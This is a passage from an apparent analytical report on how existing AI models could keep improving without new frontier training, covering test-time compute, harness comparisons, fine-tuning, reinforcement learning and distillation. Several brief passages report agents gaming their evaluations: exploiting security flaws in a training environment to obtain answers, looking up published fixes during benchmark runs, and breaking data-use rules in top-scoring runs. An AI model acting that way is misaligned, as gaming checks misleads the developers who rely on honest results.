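| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
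| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's gain looks small only because its usual budget is already close to the extended one. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens, whereas on HealthBench they had all levelled off within 16,000. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. In separate tests on 71 computer-security exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

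McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so their curves can't fall. When they scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On four of the five benchmarks, more than 90% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

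Li and colleagues got less favourable results when they made agents keep working until the conversation reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, as models lost correct answers they had found in shorter runs. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, accuracy kept improving significantly up to 112,000 tokens, but not between 112,000 and 128,000. Advice from GPT-5 raised the scores of the models that received it, but those scores still levelled off or fell as runs got longer.

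A fixed budget can cover one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs using the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On SWE-bench Pro, where each attempt needs many steps, they raised the score only from 67.3% to 70.1%. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

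### Several agents at once

Agents working in parallel can also divide a task or check one another's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, a team without communication scored 70.0% lower than a single agent. Extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

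The teams may have had more computation than the single agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that although Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens, single agents averaged 7.2 turns and coordinated teams averaged 27.7. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents and teams with equal reasoning budgets on questions that require combining several facts. One agent did as well as a team or better, possibly because information gets lost in messages between agents.

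Teams of agents can still use a large budget well when the work divides into separate goals. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a GPT-5 team that writes programs and proves them correct. Giving one team the whole budget worked better than splitting it between two independent copies, up to about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked step by step, splitting became better at about 22 calls.

### What training made possible

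Longer reasoning helps current models largely because post-training taught them to use it. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small pre-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version they had trained further by reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, the training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% and average response length from about 3,200 to 6,500 tokens. The trained model also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3.

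The researchers then tried to produce the same gain without changing the original model's weights. Making it begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest of the gain. But using the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed raised accuracy to 18.4%. This affected only about 4% of the tokens, so most of the gain from training came from a small number of token choices.

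Researchers disagree about whether such training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In one experiment from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. This suggests that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues instead that training encourages correct reasoning, which a count of correct final answers can miss. On either view, training can make a single attempt much more useful when nobody can check hundreds of them.

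During a pause, existing models would keep their reasoning skills, and users could still give them more computation per answer. But older models may reach a point where more computation no longer helps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off earlier than the newer ones, most of which kept improving.

### What cheaper attempts buy

If better chips or software cut the cost of running a model by a factor of ten, the same money buys ten attempts instead of one. With *p* = 0.2, independent attempts and a reliable checker, that raises the chance of success from 20% to 89%. A harness that stops at the first success makes about 4.5 of the ten attempts on average. If the price of an attempt has fallen from $5 to 50 cents, those attempts cost an average of $2.23.

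Brown and colleagues found a similar effect using 2024 prices. Five attempts with DeepSeek's model cost 3.6 cents per task and solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite. A single attempt cost 13 cents with GPT-4o and solved 24.0%, and cost 17 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 26.7%. All three models used the same harness, but the comparison again relies on the hidden tests to identify the successful attempt. A cheaper model isn't always the better choice. On competition programming, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model usually solved more problems than an 8-billion-parameter one with the same amount of computation.

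Lower prices also make expensive methods practical. If prices fell tenfold, the best-of-100 checker in Davidson and colleagues' comparison would cost 20 times the old price of a single answer, down from 200 times.

How much users gain from cheaper tokens depends on the task. If the price falls tenfold, the same money buys ten times as many tokens. At the rates McFadyen and colleagues measured, that would add about 12 points on FrontierMath, one point on SWE-bench Pro and almost nothing on HealthBench.

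## Whether harness gains run out without stronger models

During a pause, engineers could keep improving the harnesses around existing models for years. This work may keep producing gains, or the gains may stop once it has recovered a fixed amount of ability that poor software was wasting.

### Two views of what a harness adds

A simple formula separates the two views. Let *m* be the share of tasks that a model could complete if the harness never got in its way. Let *f* be the fraction of those tasks that it fails because of the harness, for instance because the context window fills up or a finished answer has the wrong format. The pass rate is then

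*p* = *m*(1 − *f*)

Suppose *m* is 80% and *f* is 30%, so the system passes 56% of its tasks. Repairing every fault raises the pass rate to 80%, and it can then rise further only if *m* increases. On the fixed-amount view, only training can raise *m* by much, whereas on the continuing view, new tools, subagents and ways of checking work can raise it too, with no obvious limit.

Zhang and colleagues argue in detail that the harness matters, treating an agent as a control loop. The harness determines what goes into the model's input, what information carries over, and which errors are reported back to the model. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but it can't correct one that the harness doesn't report. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and to models of similar ability. Part of their evidence comes from a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small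 set of SWE-bench tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness.

The case for the fixed-amount view rests on the failures that remain after engineers repair a harness. As the harness improved in the travel-planning search described earlier, fewer runs failed by looping or running out of steps, but more failed by delivering a poor plan. Feedback can show a model that its plan is wrong, but the model may still be unable to find a better one.

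### Thirty-five releases of one harness

To test whether a harness can keep improving results without a stronger model, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with ten minutes per attempt.

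The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average. Individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%, and early ones such as v0.0.14 had the highest rates. The correlation between a release's place in the series and its pass rate was 0.208, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.231).

Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The opening prompt grew by about 8%, and the model took 18% more turns, each of which resent the whole conversation. In v0.1.5, released a day after v0.1.4, the developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents their output. Token use rose 52%, while the pass rate stayed at 26%.

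The harness had a larger effect on whether the model submitted a fix than on whether the fix was right. Depending on the harness release, the model submitted a fix in 52% to 94% of tasks and a correct fix in 23% to 39%. The fixed-amount view predicts this result when most of the remaining mistakes come from the model.

The experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Pass rates varied by 16 points across releases, which suggests a random scatter of about 4 points per release. With that much scatter, the experiment would detect a steady rise four times in five only if the rise totaled at least about 6 points over the whole series. The ten-minute limit may also have hurt later releases, which took more turns. Releases with more new features tended to score higher (correlation 0.438), so harmful changes may have offset useful ones. The series also covers less than seven months, from Qwen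 Code's first appearance in August 2025 to the end of the study period in February 2026.

Liu and Han made a similar comparison over a longer interval. They ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using a Claude Code release from September 2025 and one about a year newer. The old release solved 34 tasks, and the new one solved 36, 35 and 35 in three runs. The old release cost less than half as much per task because it didn't turn on extended reasoning by default.

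That test put a new model into an old harness. During a pause in frontier training, developers would instead build new harnesses for older models, which may have more weaknesses that a harness can make up for.

### Changing the harness compared with running it again

In their main experiment, Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness affects the results more than repeating a run does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. The agents had no internet access, because in earlier runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts.

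The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each combination solved. Where a cell has several numbers, each is the result of a separate run. Technical faults reduced two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs to 43 and 44 tasks.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
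| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

No harness led consistently. Averaged over the seven models, the largest difference between two harnesses was 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Four of the models also attempted the rest of SWE-bench Verified, about 445 tasks. On those tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses had a 90% confidence interval within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

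Changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. OpenCode stopped when a single reply reached its maximum length, whereas Claude Code asked the model to continue. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. Adding Claude Code's request to OpenCode produced no clear improvement on the affected tasks, even though the early stop looks like a simple fault that raises *f*. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

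Moving from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5 adds between 51 and 60 points on the hard tasks, depending on the harness, which is about four times the largest harness effect in the experiment. But the four models from GLM-5.3-Flash to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all solved between 18 and 27 tasks, and among them the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model. This fits Zhang and colleagues' narrower claim about models of similar ability.

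### Claw-SWE-Bench and the adapter problem

Other researchers have found much larger differences. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, compared five harnesses on 350 software problems in eight programming languages. Every harness received the same instructions and had an hour per problem. These are the pass rates with two models:

| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
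| OpenClaw | 73.4% | 66.0% |
| Hermes Agent | 71.1% | 62.6% |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| GenericAgent | 63.1% | 38.6% |
| NanoBot | 60.9% | 47.4% |

The gap between the best and worst harness is 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 points with the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash. The gap between the best and worst of nine models in OpenClaw is 29.4 points, so the harness mattered nearly as much as the model. Each combination of model and harness ran only once.

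A harness can also score badly because of its adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues first ran OpenClaw with a minimal adapter, which required GLM 5.1 to write out its changes as text in a strict format. The benchmark couldn't apply that text in 69.1% of tasks, and the pass rate was 19.1%. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the software extracted the changes, which raised the pass rate to 73.4%. The model had already solved about 62% of the tasks where the benchmark could apply its text, so most of the 54-point gain probably came from recovering work lost to formatting errors. The full adapter therefore mainly lowered *f* in the formula.

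All five harnesses in the table used full adapters, so this fault doesn't explain the 27.4-point spread. But harness rankings change between benchmarks. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses, NanoBot scored highest and OpenClaw lowest. Here OpenClaw came first with both models, and NanoBot came last with one and second to last with the other. A wide spread may therefore partly reflect how well each harness suits a particular benchmark.

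A good harness can make up for a weaker model. Switching from Qwen 3.6-flash to GLM 5.1 added 24.5 points in the GenericAgent harness but only 7.4 in OpenClaw. Qwen 3.6-flash in OpenClaw outscored GLM 5.1 in GenericAgent.

### Other comparisons of harnesses and models

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK with two models on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses using the same model, and by 4 to 10 points between models in the same harness. They ran each task once with each combination of model and harness, and only the 8-point difference was unlikely to come from chance.

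Token use varied far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Vats and Golev acknowledge that some of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. *Harness or Model?* (2026) documents monitoring software that counted cached tokens twice for some harnesses and once for others.

A larger benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), suggests that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. Liu and Han report that scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Comparing twelve results instead of five tends to widen the range, but only by a factor of about 1.4, so the models still varied more than twice as much as the harnesses after adjusting for this. Most combinations ran only once, so random variation between runs might account for part of either range.

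The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two company-built harnesses with METR's two defaults, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One default is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other asks an advisor subagent for a strategy before each action. With these models, neither Claude Code nor Codex appeared to outperform the fairly simple defaults, although both are much larger products.

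### When a better harness helps most

Most of these results agree once the starting point is taken into account. A harness with an obvious fault leaves a lot of room for improvement, as with the minimal OpenClaw adapter or LangChain's agent, which often stopped without testing its work. A tight context window does too. Lewis's modified harness, for example, helped in small windows but not in the largest one.

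Weaker models often depend more on the harness, as Qwen 3.6-flash did in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites an experiment in which a planning step made weaker models more accurate but mainly saved money for stronger ones. But the harness can have a small effect even on a weak model. In Liu and Han's experiment, the weakest model's score varied by less than 5 points between harnesses on the larger task set.

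Switching from one mature harness to another usually brings only small gains. Even the automated search in Meta-Harness barely beat a good hand-built harness on Terminal-Bench with Claude Opus 4.6.

A harness that is mature for programming may still be poor for other work. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests agents on spatial biology, which studies where genes and cells are active within tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic coding harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a specialised harness called Latch. Switching from Claude Code to Latch raised its score by 13.6 points, far more than the 3-point gap between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet in Claude Code.

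Specialised harnesses don't always help. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) examined agents for engineering simulation and found that, on every benchmark it repeated, at least one general-purpose harness matched or beat the specialised system's published score. On one benchmark, four general-purpose harnesses reached 100%, while the specialised system had scored 91.7%. The published scores may come from older models, in which case newer models have learned to do what the specialised harnesses once did.

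Both views may therefore be partly right. Gains could level off within each kind of work while the total keeps growing, as engineers build good harnesses for fields that lack them. How long this could continue during a pause depends on how many such fields remain and how much the existing models can do in them.

### What the tests leave out

Most of the evidence comes from repairing software. Liu and Han also tested spreadsheet editing and data analysis, and the harnesses performed similarly there too, but they used only one model for those tasks. Harnesses for programming are unusually mature because the field has automatic tests and many competing products.

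Some of the benchmarks leave little room for higher scores. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the larger SWE-bench set in all three harnesses, so there is almost no room for one to pull ahead. The 45 hard tasks also leave less room than they appear to, because eight of them were not solved by any combination in the first round of runs. A flat score on such a benchmark can mean that no more solvable tasks are left, even if harnesses are still improving.

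The comparisons each cover a year or less, and all took place while companies kept releasing new models. Harness developers had little reason to fit their software to an old model that users were about to leave. During a pause, they could spend years learning one model's weaknesses. Companies also train some models for particular harnesses. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, so making a new harness suit an old model might take time or fine-tuning.

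These comparisons are also weak evidence about entirely new kinds of tool. An agent can repair ordinary software with a command line and a file editor, both of which existed before language models. A new scientific instrument or simulator would add nothing to its SWE-bench score. In the experiments on retrieval and tools, feedback from Lean raised GPT-5.6 Sol's total from 4 theorems to more than 40. If engineers invent other tools this useful during a pause, *m* could rise sharply for some tasks even though coding harnesses have levelled off.

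### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would keep a set of models fixed while a well-funded team improved their harness for at least two years. Let *M*₀ be one of the original models and *H*₀ the best harness at the start, and let *Mₜ* and *Hₜ* be the best available after time *t*. The researchers would measure two gains:

*G*(*t*) = *p*(*M*₀, *Hₜ*) − *p*(*M*₀, *H*₀)

*N*(*t*) = *p*(*Mₜ*, *H*₀) − *p*(*M*₀, *H*₀)

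*G* is what better harnesses add to an old model, and *N* is what new models add in the old harness. The experiment would work like this:

1. The researchers choose several open-weight models, from weak to strong, and keep copies of the weights. They start from a mature harness, so that repairing obvious faults doesn't count as progress.
2. The team improves the harness for these models and may connect new tools. It saves a version every six months.
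3. Other people write private test tasks after each version is finished, in programming and several other fields. The researchers run the old and new harnesses on the same new tasks.
4. The old harness gets the same budget as the new one, including repeated attempts and a realistic way to choose among them.
5. The researchers run each year's new models in the old harness to measure *N*.

The equal budget in step 4 matters because, as *Doc2Harness* (2026) notes, studies that revise a harness can't tell whether gains come from the revisions or from more search. The tasks also need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) could serve as an example, since GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, completed only 37 of its 77 tasks.

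The experiment would need many runs. If two harnesses disagree on a fraction *d* of tasks, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference *δ* four times in five is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.8*d*/*δ*²

Liu and Han's harnesses produced different results on about 14% of tasks in the first round. At that rate, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 440 tasks, and a 2-point difference about 2,700. If nearly all the differing results come from random variation between runs, running each harness six times on 450 tasks would measure the difference on those tasks with precision similar to that of one run on 2,700.

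A single task can need even more repeated runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same combination than between the averages of the six combinations. They estimate that ranking the agents reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores, so the researchers would also have to check how each result was obtained.

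If *G* rose during the first year and then stayed within 2 points while *N* kept growing, the fixed-amount view would be right for that kind of work. A steady rise in *G* during the second year, at an equal budget, would support the continuing view. Results for tasks that use newly invented tools should be reported separately, because an average dominated by mature fields could hide a large gain on them.

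Researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment now by using archived software to test an old and a new model, each in an old and a new harness. Liu and Han's comparison of Claude Code releases already covers the newer model in both harnesses. Testing an older model in both would be more informative about a pause in frontier training.

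## Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning and distillation extend an existing model's value through further training, so its weights do not stay strictly fixed. Both can produce gains where work on the harness has stalled. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model work on a geometry problem while also repairing the program that scored its answers. The model's score levelled off when its weights were frozen but kept improving when the researchers trained it along the way.

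### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

In full fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of the output they want, and the training algorithm adjusts every weight to make that output more likely. For each weight, the computer has to store the direction of the next change and a running record of past changes. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

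A low-rank adapter (LoRA) avoids most of this cost by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For a matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, the adapted version is

*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The number *r* is called the rank, and *α* sets the size of the addition. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which together hold *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers, while *W* holds *m* × *n*.

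A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only 131,072. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, has seven matrices with about 218 million weights in total, while a rank-16 adapter for the whole layer has 1.3 million. Because adapters are so small, a server can keep one copy of the original model in memory and run many adapted versions of it at the same time.

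In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, adapters applied to all the main weight matrices learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets. They learned less efficiently when the dataset was too large for them to absorb. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, so two models that score equally on one test may still behave differently elsewhere.

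### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Fine-tuning on examples requires someone to supply good answers. Reinforcement learning only requires a way to check them, such as a test suite or a known solution to a mathematics problem. A common version works like this:

1. The model attempts each problem several times.
2. The checker grades every attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
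3. The algorithm subtracts the average grade for that problem from each attempt's grade.
4. It adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already sometimes succeeds.

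Reinforcement learning also extracts very little information from each attempt. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each grade carries one bit, the grades carry about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million numbers, more than enough to store that information, which explains why such adapters matched full fine-tuning in these experiments.

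A model can also earn the reward by cheating. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how, during training, agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws in their test environment and obtained answers through a service that supplies software packages. The developers responded by restricting what the agents could access.

A company can use these methods to build a commercial product on another company's open weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model that started as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, first continued pre-training the model on a large body of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, in the same harness its customers use. The model scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

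Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can add abilities, but Cursor has some evidence that it can. Training raised both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts. Cursor's continued pre-training also contributed to the result. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, the better the model predicted code after this stage, the better it did in an identical round of reinforcement learning. Continued pre-training is more like ordinary pre-training than a small adjustment, which could affect how a training cap treats it.

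### What small training runs have achieved

Three cases show how much fine-tuning and distillation can achieve on a modest budget. AIME 2024 tests competition mathematics, and a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour.

| Starting model | Further training | Test | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's work | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 49.5% | $2,000 |
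| Qwen3-8B, partly trained | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU-hours |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Copying what reinforcement learning changed in another model | AIME 2024 | 48.3% | 58.3% | 32 GPU-hours |

The first case comes from *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026). The $2,000 paid for 40 GPU-days of running the stronger model, GLM-4.6, and training on its output. The team had access to only 32 GPUs.

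Shen and colleagues saved money mainly by simplifying the training data. The usual approach is to insert a bug into a project, have a strong model fix it and run tests to confirm the repair. They instead picked a random function and gave the strong model a vague report of a bug near it. The model described whatever change it made, then attempted the same change again from the description alone. They kept records of both attempts as training data. In experiments with up to 7,400 records, checking how closely the two changes agreed made no difference to the trained model's score. A model can still learn from imperfect repairs how to search a project and turn an instruction into an edit.

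The reinforcement learning result is from Qwen's developers. The training would have cost around $37,000 at about $2 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Shen and colleagues' budget.

The last result comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Another team had reached a comparable score by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-1.7B, using 32 GPUs for at least a week, or more than 5,000 GPU-hours. The 32 GPU-hours exclude the reinforcement learning already done on the other model. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain is equivalent to three problems. On AIME 2025, the gain was 6.4 points.

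Training can also let a small model match a much larger one on a narrow task. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to match symptoms to diseases, one of the tasks in the Meta-Harness experiments. The trained model performed about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did in a harness that Claude Code had designed for the larger model.

### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, developers follow three steps:

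1. They collect prompts and have the teacher answer them. If they have access to the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, they can record those as well.
2. They train the student to give the teacher's answers a high probability.
3. They test the student and the teacher on tasks that were not in the training data.

When the developers have only the teacher's answers, the student's training minimises the loss

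*L* = −Σₜ log *π*ₛ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before it, and *π*ₛ is the probability the student assigns to that token. A token the student assigns a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it assigns 90% adds 0.1.

A student model trained only on text its teacher wrote never learns to recover from mistakes the teacher doesn't make. After one such mistake, the student is in an unfamiliar situation and tends to make more, which makes this method weaker on long tasks.

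On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers during training while the teacher's probabilities serve as grades. With *π*ₜₑₐ for the teacher's probability, the loss becomes the average, over the student's own answers, of

*L* = Σₜ [log *π*ₛ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) − log *π*ₜₑₐ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)]

A token generated by the student adds 3.9 to the loss if its probability was 50% under the student and 1% under the teacher, and adds nothing if its probability was 50% under both.

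Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A small student model treated the question as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The phrases that led to the wrong answer received the heaviest penalties. The final answer received almost none, because it followed predictably from the earlier mistake. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole response a single low score.

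Grading each token makes training much cheaper. Qwen's developers applied both methods to the same partly trained 8-billion-parameter student:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not published |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab obtained a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base. Ordinary distillation on 400,000 prompts brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. The second stage took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, or roughly 0.05% of the compute used to train GPT-3. By extrapolation, reaching 70% with ordinary distillation alone would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute as the second stage,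 depending on whether the teacher's answers already existed.

A teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student. The lab used the finished Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model. This teacher had the same number of parameters as the student but more training.

These figures exclude the resources used to produce the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab measured this difference by improving a model with reinforcement learning and then distilling the result back into the original version. Distillation reached the same level with 50 to 100 times less compute, because reinforcement learning finds a good strategy through trial and error, whereas distillation only copies it. If someone improved an existing model during a pause, others with access to it could therefore reproduce the improvement with far less compute.

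The last stage of training for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash merged the skills of more than 40 teachers, some with different designs from the student's.

### What students lose and whether they can surpass the teacher

Shen and colleagues' student model scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.8% for its teacher, GLM-4.6. Training closed about 69% of the original gap between them. With a weaker teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, the student scored 46.6%, compared with the teacher's 50.5%. The two teachers produced equally good students from small amounts of training data, and the stronger teacher produced better ones only with more data.

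A student can also fall short of its teacher in ways that a single benchmark score doesn't show. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy. Facts are harder to pass on than methods, and DeepSeek's developers attribute performance on knowledge-heavy tests largely to pre-training. Students can also do worse on long tasks. Shen and colleagues trained their student on records of up to 32,000 tokens. With a context window of that size, it scored about the same as Devstral Small 2, another open-weight model, but when the window doubled, it scored 54.2% and Devstral scored 59.1%.

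A student can match its teacher on a narrow subject. Shen and colleagues trained a separate student on 8,000 records from each of three software projects, for about $1,300 per project. On problems from Django, the student scored 52.2% and the teacher 51.2%. On SymPy, the student scored 51.1% and the teacher 48.9%. Both differences could be due to chance, and on the third project, Sphinx, the student was 6 points behind. Shen and colleagues think a student can catch up because it has learned the project's code, while the teacher has to read it afresh for each task.

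Imitating a weaker teacher usually makes a student worse. Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 to imitate a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3%. The student's score fell to about 50%. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise warns that copying weaker models can damage abilities the student already has.

Feng and colleagues found a way around this problem by copying only what reinforcement learning had changed in the small teacher. For each token, they calculated

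*Δ* = log *π*ₐ − log *π*_b

where *π*ₐ is the small model's probability for the token after reinforcement learning and *π*_b is its probability before. If training had raised a token's probability from 10% to 30%, *Δ* is 1.1, and the student receives a reward for choosing that token. If training had made the token less likely, the student receives a penalty. This raised the student from 56.7% to 63.1%, nearly 12 points above the small teacher. A stronger student, Qwen3-4B, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

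A frozen teacher therefore limits how much a student can learn by imitation, but some other kinds of training don't have this limit. Shen and colleagues expect students to exceed their teachers only slightly, and suggest that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve the strongest models, which have no stronger teacher. During a pause, distillation could bring many small models closer to the best existing ones, but improving the best ones would require reinforcement learning or some other source of new information.

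### Forgetting and narrow gains

Training on one subject can damage unrelated abilities. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its internal company documents, then tested its knowledge of them and its ability to follow instructions:

| Version | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
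| The 70/30 version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in ordinary conversations prevented most of the damage but reduced how much the model learned. A better repair, shown in the last row, used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and restored the lost behaviour on general prompts. Training with low-rank adapters didn't solve the problem, since the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its original behaviour.

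Repairs of this kind would be useful during a pause, because a company could train an old model on new documents, restore its general behaviour and repeat the process later. But the experiment covered only one round, so it doesn't show whether small losses would build up over repeated rounds.

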